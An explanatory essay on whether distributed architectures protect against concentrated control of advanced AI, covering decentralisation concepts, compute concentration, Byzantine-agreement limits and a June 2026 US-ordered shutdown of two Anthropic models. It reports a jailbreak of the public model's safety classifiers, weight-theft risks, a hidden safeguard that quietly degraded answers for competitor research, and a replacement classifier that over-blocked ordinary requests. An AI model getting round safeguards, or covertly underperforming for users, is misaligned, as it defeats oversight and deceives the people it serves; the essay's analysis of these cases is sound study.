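# Distributed architectures as a defence against concentration of power in advanced AI, and their limits

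## What distributed AI means, and the argument for and against it

Distributed AI is artificial intelligence that runs on many machines or in many places. The term covers models trained on computers at several sites, copies of a model that run on people's own hardware, and networks in which many AI programs work together. Engineers have built distributed systems for decades, mainly because they keep working when a part breaks. More recently, people have also argued for them on political grounds. A handful of companies make the most capable AI, so a government can shut down a leading model by ordering one company to do it, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

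People who favour distribution think advanced AI is safer when many independent actors hold it, because no company, government or intruder can then seize it or switch it off in one move. Critics reply that someone still has to admit members to the network, judge work and change the rules, and that whoever does those jobs becomes the new centre of power. They also worry that wider access to AI would let more people use it to cause harm.

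### Many machines and many owners

A distributed system runs on many machines or in many places, whoever controls them. In a decentralised system, many independent parties share control, and none can decide alone. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes much confusion.

A company that trains one model across three of its own data centres, much as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, may be able to carry on from a saved copy if one site burns down. It has removed a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. But one executive can still halt all three sites or change what the model learns. That executive is a single point of control, and adding more data centres doesn't change that. An opinion piece in Fair Observer describes Google DeepMind as developing "in-house decentralization technologies". Technology used in-house can distribute only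 the machines, which the company still controls.

A system can also have many owners but keep all its hardware in one place. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) point out in *Defining Decentralization* that cryptocurrency nodes, the computers that keep a currency's records, may all sit in one data centre or even on one host machine. A single power cut could then shut them all down, even if different people own them.

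Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed splitting "decentralised" into three senses. (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, with no official master copy.) In the summary that *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) gives, they are:

- **Architectural:** how many computers make up the system.
- **Political:** how many people or organisations control those computers.
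- **Logical:** whether the system's data and interface form one object or many. The usual test is to imagine cutting the system in half, users included, and asking whether both halves would keep working separately.

The company with three data centres is decentralised architecturally but centralised politically, and also logically, because all three sites work on one model. A public blockchain aims to be decentralised architecturally and politically, but it is logically centralised because everyone on it has to accept the same record.

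A reply to Buterin published by the investment firm a16z argues that the word should be used only in its political sense, because engineers already have "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural one. That seems right when the question is who can seize an AI system. Architecture still matters for shutdowns, because a government can switch off the machines on its own territory without taking over any organisation.

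Federated learning shows how far the senses can come apart. It is a way of training one model on data that never leaves its owners, such as the patient records of several hospitals. In the standard version, which *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) sets out, a central server picks some of the participants (the "clients") and sends them the current model. Each client trains on its own data and sends back its changes. The server combines these and updates the model:

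θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · φ(all the clients' gradients in round t)

Here θ(t) is the model in round t, and a gradient is the direction of change to the model that would most increase its error on a client's data. η is the size of the step taken in the opposite direction, and φ is the rule the server uses to combine the clients' answers, such as averaging.

Machine-learning researchers often call this decentralised, because the data and the training stay with the clients. But the clients all communicate through one server, which makes the network a star, the centralised form in the scheme the engineer Paul Baran drew up in the 1960s. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the server as a potential single point of failure. Szeląg and colleagues resolve the conflict by asking anyone who uses the word to specify what is decentralised and with respect to what. The hospitals'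 system is decentralised with respect to ownership of the data and centralised with respect to authority over combining the updates.

Clients can exchange updates directly with their neighbours instead of through a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that even then, a central authority may still set up the learning task. Removing the server can therefore leave one party in control of what everyone trains.

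### The layers of AI, and who holds them

AI also has layers, and one layer can be distributed while another is concentrated. Chips go into data centres, where developers train models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Companies then serve the model, meaning they run it for users. The top layer is agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis that divides AI more coarsely, into four layers, describes the hardware layer as extremely concentrated.

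TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and SMIC of China with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares include chips for phones and laptops, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. Nvidia leads in the design of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of over 13 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all makers together had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then, which gives Nvidia about two thirds of the total.

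Ownership of data centres is less concentrated, but it is also becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

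The developers that train the leading models mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025 for research, training and serving combined. OpenAI used the most, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind (1.6 million), Anthropic (1.2 million), Meta's AI lab (1.0 million) and SpaceXAI (0.6 million). These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at that point, but that may change. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the top two start with a 20% share, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and use about 80% within five years. Compute is already more concentrated by country. In the data charted in Poleg's *Where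 frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and they rent from some of the same companies. Amazon, Google and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave have all signed deals with both. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI (now part of SpaceX). An order, an outage or a change of policy at one cloud company could therefore disrupt several developers on the same day. Engineers speak of a common cause when one event makes seemingly independent parties fail together, and counting five developers at the training layer does not reveal this one.

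Control of weights is harder to measure, because weights are a file that can be copied. A company that keeps its weights secret controls every copy. Once it releases them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, each download is a complete working copy, and market share is a poor measure of who controls them.

Running those copies for many users still takes data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, and the big clouds offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So a model that anyone may copy can still reach its users through one of three companies. Revenue is another rough measure of concentration at this layer. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

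There is no standard measure yet of how concentrated control over AI agents is, but it depends largely on where their models run. A cloud company is a single point of control for an agent that sends it every request, but not for one that runs an open-weight model on its owner's laptop. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues expect billions of personal agents with access to private data, and they want a decentralised framework partly so that running these agents does not require a surveillance state.

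Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center surveyed the alternatives in October 2026, drawing on thirty-six interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They concluded that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist in every other layer. This is good evidence that those layers can be decentralised but weaker evidence that they are, because a working alternative can have hardly any users.

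### The argument for distribution

Two different dangers tend to run together in this debate. Capture means taking over a system, or the body that runs it, to serve the captor's own ends. Misuse means using an AI capability to cause serious harm, and anyone with access can do it. Distribution affects the two very differently, so the argument needs stating twice. For capture it goes roughly like this:

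1. Whoever directs the most capable AI will have great power over everyone else.
2. If one body directs it, a captor only has to take over that body. The captor may be a government, an intruder or the body's own leadership.
3. If many independent parties direct it, a captor has to take over enough of them to decide for the rest.
4. Taking over many parties is harder than taking over one.
5. So advanced AI is less likely to end up in one captor's hands when many independent parties direct it.

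The same steps work for switching a system off. Singh and colleagues make a version of the argument, writing that spreading responsibility and control makes one compromised component less likely to cause catastrophic failure.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and in particular on the parties being independent, as some invented numbers show. If any one party has a 10% chance of being captured, the risk with a single party in charge is 10%. With five parties, of which a captor needs three, the risk drops to just under 1%, provided that the captures are independent. But if there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that brings down all five at once, such as a law that binds them all or a flaw in software they share, the risk rises to nearly 6%. Most of the protection is then lost, and adding more parties cannot reduce the risk below 5%.

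For misuse the argument has to take another route:

1. Any holder of advanced AI may misuse it, including a sole holder.
2. If there is a sole holder, its victims have no AI of equal strength to defend themselves with.
3. If there are many holders, the victims or their allies do have it.
4. Defence with AI keeps pace with attack with AI.
5. So misuse does less damage when many parties hold advanced AI.

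Premise 4 is a bet about technology that could be good in one field and terrible in another. AI that finds security flaws in software also helps to fix them. Defending against an engineered disease is harder, because people have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine while the disease is already spreading.

The risk of misuse also grows with the number of holders. If each independently has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic, the chance that at least one tries is about 5% with five holders and about 63% with a hundred. Capturing a distributed system requires winning over several holders, but any one of them can misuse it alone, so a person can accept the argument about capture and still oppose giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities. Whether someone favours distribution in general seems to depend on which danger they fear more and whether they think defence can keep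 up.

### What a network still has to do

The main objection to the capture argument grants that many parties may hold the machines. It then asks who coordinates them. Any network whose members work on something together has to get these jobs done:

- **Admit members.** Someone, or some rule, has to settle who counts as a member and how much each one counts.
- **Agree on a shared record.** The members need one account of who did what, who owns what and which version of the model is current.
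- **Judge contributions.** A member may send in useless work, copy someone else's, or slip a hidden backdoor into the model. Many networks leave the checking to validators, participants who score the work of others and so affect what the network accepts and rewards.
- **Help members find each other.** A newcomer needs addresses, and whoever keeps the directory can leave people out.
- **Pay them.** Someone has to put a price on data and computing time, and to deal with free riders.
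- **Change the rules.** All software needs repairs. Whoever can approve a new version can alter every other item on this list.

Each job could create a new centre of control. Singh and colleagues favour decentralised AI, but their own proposals carry this risk. They hope for a system without a coordinator, and criticise federated learning because its central server concentrates control. Yet they propose a network of "resource-rich super-nodes" to keep bad actors in check, and suggest intermediaries to bargain with buyers for data owners, most of whom would have no time to do it themselves. They say the super-nodes would not compromise the system's decentralisation, but that depends on how many there are and who picks them.

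Blockchains are an obvious source of evidence because their designers set out to do without a centre. Sai, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Centralization in Public Blockchain Systems*, reviewed the research and found 13 aspects of centralisation across six layers, from governance down to the network itself. This does not prove that power gathers in all the places where it can, but it does mean that finding no centralisation in one aspect is weak evidence that the whole system is decentralised. *SoK* (2022), another review, splits blockchain decentralisation into five facets (consensus, network, wealth, governance and transactions). A network's computers could be widely spread while a few people own most of its currency.

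The internet is an older example. Its basic protocol let every machine send and receive, but highly centralised services for knowledge, communication and commerce grew on top of it. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* observes that people who try to decentralise those services often assume that decentralising the technology will also spread political power.

Defenders of distribution can fairly reply that a body which only admits members has much less power than a company that owns the chips, the weights and the user accounts. A network can give the six jobs to six different groups, and if the software is open, unhappy members can copy it and leave. The objection is strongest where one group ends up with several of the jobs, or where members who leave lose everything they have built up.

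### Fake members and dishonest ones

Two results from computer science support the objection, the first of which concerns who can join a network. Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can join without an operator's approval. Members are identified only by the names they use when replying to messages, so one party can pose as a thousand members. John Douceur of Microsoft Research called this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

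Douceur considered making every name prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a hard puzzle. This only limits the problem, because a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can still pass as ten members. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, the party can reuse one machine for each test and pass as any number of members. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails once enough fake members can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. That authority may be hard to notice. For example, a network that tells its members apart by internet address relies on ICANN, the body that oversees the allocation of addresses.

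This does not show that the authority has to run anything beyond admission. A network can still make extra names expensive. Bitcoin bases influence on computing work, and other networks base it on stake, which is tokens that members lock in the network. This makes cheating cost money, but it also lets richer members buy more influence.

The other result concerns the shared record. If a network has a fixed list of members, and up to f of them may lie, collude or stay silent, it needs at least 3f + 1 members for the honest ones to agree. Four members can therefore cope with one dishonest member, and a hundred can cope with 33. According to Szeląg and colleagues, nobody can guarantee reliable agreement once a third of the members are dishonest.

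Because f of the members may never answer, the members have to act once n − f have replied. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were dishonest, they could say "yes" to one group and "no" to the other, and the two groups would record different things. To be sure that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f has to be larger than f, which means n > 3f.

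The 3f + 1 rule depends on how messages are sent. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who in 1982 described the problem as one of generals with traitors among them, proved it for messages that always arrive on time but carry no signature. If messages arrive on time and carry unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, as on the internet, the rule applies even with signatures. If there is no limit on delay, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision when even one member may crash, so protocols have to use randomness. Bitcoin, which has no membership list, instead needs honest parties to hold most of the computing power and messages to travel quickly, and its agreement is always very probable, not certain.

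The 3f + 1 rule counts members, so a Sybil attack can defeat it. One party posing as 34 of 100 members can break the guarantee alone. An open network can count stake or computing work instead of members, but the one-third limit then applies to that resource, and the guarantee depends heavily on how evenly the members share it.

### Measuring concentration

Researchers mostly use three measures for this. Suppose four parties hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake in a network.

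The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold enough of a resource to control the system. It is not much use when quoted without its threshold, because the threshold can change the result. If control takes a majority, the coefficient here is 2, because the largest holder has 40% and the largest two have 70%. If a third is enough to block every decision, as under the 3f + 1 rule, the coefficient falls to 1.

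Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure market competition. It is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The index runs from near 0 (many tiny holders) to 1 (a single holder). Dividing 1 by the index gives about 3.3, so this network is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal members.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to nearly 1 when one holder has almost everything. Here it is 0.25. The coefficient is a poor guide to how widely control is spread, because two parties with half each have a Gini of 0 but together run the whole system.

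By the shares given above, the chipmaking market has a Nakamoto coefficient of 1, because TSMC alone holds a majority, and a Herfindahl index of about 0.53. Epoch AI's figures imply that three or four companies own most AI computing power. Owning most of the chips does not give them control of all AI, because chips do not work like votes.

Szeląg and colleagues object that such measures are based on what each party holds and leave out how the parties depend on each other. If the 40% and 30% holders in the example turn out to have the same owner, the Nakamoto coefficient for a majority drops from 2 to 1 and the Herfindahl index rises to 0.54. If the 40% holder instead splits its stake among forty accounts of 1% each, which is a Sybil attack on the statistics, the Nakamoto coefficient rises to 3 and the Herfindahl index falls to 0.14, even though the holder's total stake is unchanged. Anyone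 reading stake figures for a real network, such as the AI network Bittensor, has to ask whether they refer to people or accounts.

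## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A model that only one company runs has a Nakamoto coefficient of 1. In June 2026 the US government sent a letter to one such company, Anthropic, and its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline worldwide the same evening.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, with the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests on risky subjects such as hacking. When they blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations, for defending important software.

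### From the release to the return

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic left both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 up, although a source at the company told Axios that the government had called at 1pm, cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take them down.

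The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

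Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to allow Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts this group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model had been public for a little over three days before the shutdown, which kept it offline for more than eighteen days.

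### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the order, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models, but Anthropic couldn't identify them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, so an Indian engineer working in Seattle looks the same as her American colleague. Checking nationality is harder still when a request comes through another company's software, because Anthropic may then know only which company sent it.

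With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have built a citizenship check. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected users to have to prove their citizenship. But the total shutdown seems to have been deliberate rather than an accident of wording. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

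Export law let the government act quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law probably doesn't cover access to a model on a company's own servers, because users receive the model's answers but never its weights. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already covered it. The department might reply that people can use a model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*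 finds that reply weak, because the same rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and a week later the government withdrew the controls.

### What kept working

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. On the day of the order, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept Opus 4.8 and two smaller Anthropic models. Programmers could therefore still use Copilot, but without the best model.

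*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products to find every tool that called either model, including through another supplier, and to disable those tools or move them to another model. It also warned that businesses might need to check again that a replacement model was consistent with their promises to customers. Some businesses could have been affected without choosing Fable 5, because their software automatically switched to the newest model.

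Hardly any businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The disruption would probably have been far worse if the model had been in use for a year.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side the next day. He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one, and he described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

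In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases if officials applied the same standard across the industry. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

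Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it because Anthropic named the models. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask.

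Officials seem to have taken the flaw seriously. A US official told Axios that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. Anthropic later reported, however, that researchers at the same federal centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency recall looks weak.

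### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often, so some ordinary coding and debugging requests went to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps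 with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone else could find the technique.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so another developer would have had trouble working out how to avoid the same treatment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria the department would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

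### Anthropic's own restriction

Anthropic had already been limiting Fable 5 for some users, at first without telling them. It disclosed a safeguard against helping people build competing language models in the 319-page system card, the safety document that came with the models. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the original wording. The safeguard would make answers less useful when someone asked for help with, for example, designing AI chips or software for training a model across many machines. It could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or adjust a small part of its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

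Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard enforced that ban against people who would otherwise ignore it.

Researchers were furious, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Ball thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

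Anthropic apologised the day after the release, and by 11 June it had rewritten the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. The company explained, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

The restriction itself stayed in place. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's reasons for it fully legitimate, even if partly commercial, and treats only the secrecy as a serious mistake. That seems too lenient on the company, because the notice addresses Lambert's complaint about being deceived but not Howard's, that the leading lab decides who may use its model to catch up with it.

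### How few decisions it took

Many commentators described the shutdown as a kill switch, and the name fits because a small number of officials could make the decision in a day. Amazon chose to report its finding, the administration chose to send a letter, and Anthropic complied within five hours. No court or legislature had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review across government departments and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

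Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new ones to the government. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

Anthropic acted as a check for a few hours, turning down a request it could lawfully refuse and complying only with a legal order. After that, either side could keep the model offline on its own, but both had to agree to bring it back. Under proposals to share such a power among several bodies, stopping a model would also require agreement.

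The government stopped Fable 5 but didn't take it over or run it for its own ends. Even so, the power to stop a product gives officials leverage over its maker. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order. The published terms of return don't address that dispute. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to avoid another shutdown, and Bove names this as one of its incentives to appease the administration.

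The public lost one product that it had only just received, but it still had access to slightly weaker models from several companies. The episode shows that very few people control the public's access to the strongest model, which is a narrower claim than saying they control access to AI as a whole.

### What a recall is good for

The episode can also be read as favouring central control, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, repair its safeguards and put it back, giving every user the repaired version. Nobody can do that with weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, whereas someone running a downloaded model need not report to anyone. The repairs continued after July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that made them block far fewer harmless requests.

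This is a strong argument for central hosting in general, but the June 2026 shutdown is a poor example of it. A recall prevents misuse only if the model can do something harmful that other available models can't. According to Anthropic's tests, anyone could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no letter to a company could withdraw. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who defend software, a loss that the policy institute CEPA stresses.

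Anthropic could also have added the new classifier with the model still running, as it had done that same week when it changed its safeguard on competing research. Taking the model offline only prevented people from using the jailbreak in the meantime. That would have easily justified eighteen days of disruption if the jailbreak had given users access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself considers dangerous in the wrong hands.

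An owner who can correct a model centrally can also make it worse. The hidden restriction reached users through the same service as the repairs, and they could find out about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

A recall also doesn't affect copies that have already left the developer's control. Anthropic says in its *System Card* that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

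### A second supplier, or a copy of one's own

Customers could get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The shutdown removed it from all four, so buying the same model from a second provider would not have helped. The service was distributed, in the sense used earlier, but one company controlled it.

A second Anthropic model was a more useful backup, because Opus 4.8 stayed up, but it shared a supplier with the model it replaced. On 16 June, four days into the shutdown, Opus 4.8 became partly unavailable in Copilot for a time, which GitHub (2026) attributed to problems at its model provider. Nothing links that fault to the government's order.

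A model from another company would have been better. GPT-5.5 was unaffected, and anyone who had already set up their software to use it could have switched that evening with only some loss of quality. A second American supplier offered less protection for users who needed the most capable models. Axios reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold in early July while the company held daily talks with officials. An administration official had said in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Two rival companies can therefore lose their best models for the same reason if they answer to the same government. Protecting against that requires a supplier in another country, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the episode gave other nations a strong incentive to build their own frontier models.

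A copy on the user's own machines would have kept running through the shutdown. The letter bound Anthropic, so the government would have had to pursue each holder of a copy separately. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and much of the difference between them comes from the classifiers Anthropic runs alongside them, which someone with a copy could leave out. Giving every user a copy of Fable 5 would therefore have given them something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's new classifier would have run only where users chose to install it.

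Most users would also have had to rent the hardware for such a copy from a cloud company, and the government could have written to that company too. Keeping a weaker open-weight model ready as a substitute would have been cheaper for an ordinary business.

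## One national AI project or several

The June 2026 order let the US government stop a model, but Anthropic kept the weights, the staff and the computing power. Some people want the government to go further and merge the leading Western AI developers into one project under its direction. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost all intellectual work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that a government project of this kind would exist by 2027 or 2028.

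No merger has happened so far. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several in detail. It concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but tentatively suggests that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

### Racing between projects

When several companies are close to building the same powerful technology, each has a reason to skip safety work if the delay would let a rival finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level c and picks a level of caution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, and its AI is safe with probability s.

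If the teams know each other's skill, and each would mind losing to a rival as much as a disaster, the second-best team drops all caution. The best team can then win only if its caution doesn't exceed its lead in skill. If skill levels are random between 0 and 1, the lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A single team has no rivals, so it chooses full caution (s = 1) and its chance of disaster is zero.

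These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model treats caution only as a disadvantage, but Forethought points out that competition can also reward it. Customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell the difference, and rivals have the skill and motive to expose each other's mistakes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had decided them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. This is his own account of his company's good influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would disappear if there were only one employer.

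Merging the Western projects would also leave China as a rival. In the model, a longer lead allows more caution, so pooling the West's chips could make the race with China safer even though it speeds up AI. Forethought doubts it would go so well. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. The merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop at the critical moment and use the lead to improve safety.

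### Stolen weights and agreements to slow down

If several projects have built equally strong models, a thief can steal the weights from whichever has the worst security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail. It would also have more money to spend on security, and probably the best protection the government can offer.

Forethought accepts most of this but adds that a single project would be a more tempting target, so attacks on it would be more serious and might start earlier. Some security risks also grow with the number of employees and buildings, and a merged project could have more of both than the companies it replaced. The government could also protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought expects a merger to do more to keep weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the resources to try much harder.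 That seems plausible, though it depends on how well the government could secure several companies at once, and Forethought says it has no special expertise there.

The clearest advantage of a single project is that it can slow down more easily. Its managers can decide to wait, while several companies have to reach an agreement and then check that everyone keeps it. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the letter.

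### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The argument for fewer actors is stronger if some technologies would be disastrous if many actors had them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need materials that are very hard to make. If anyone could have built them at home from everyday materials, they could have been a black ball, and cities might not have survived.

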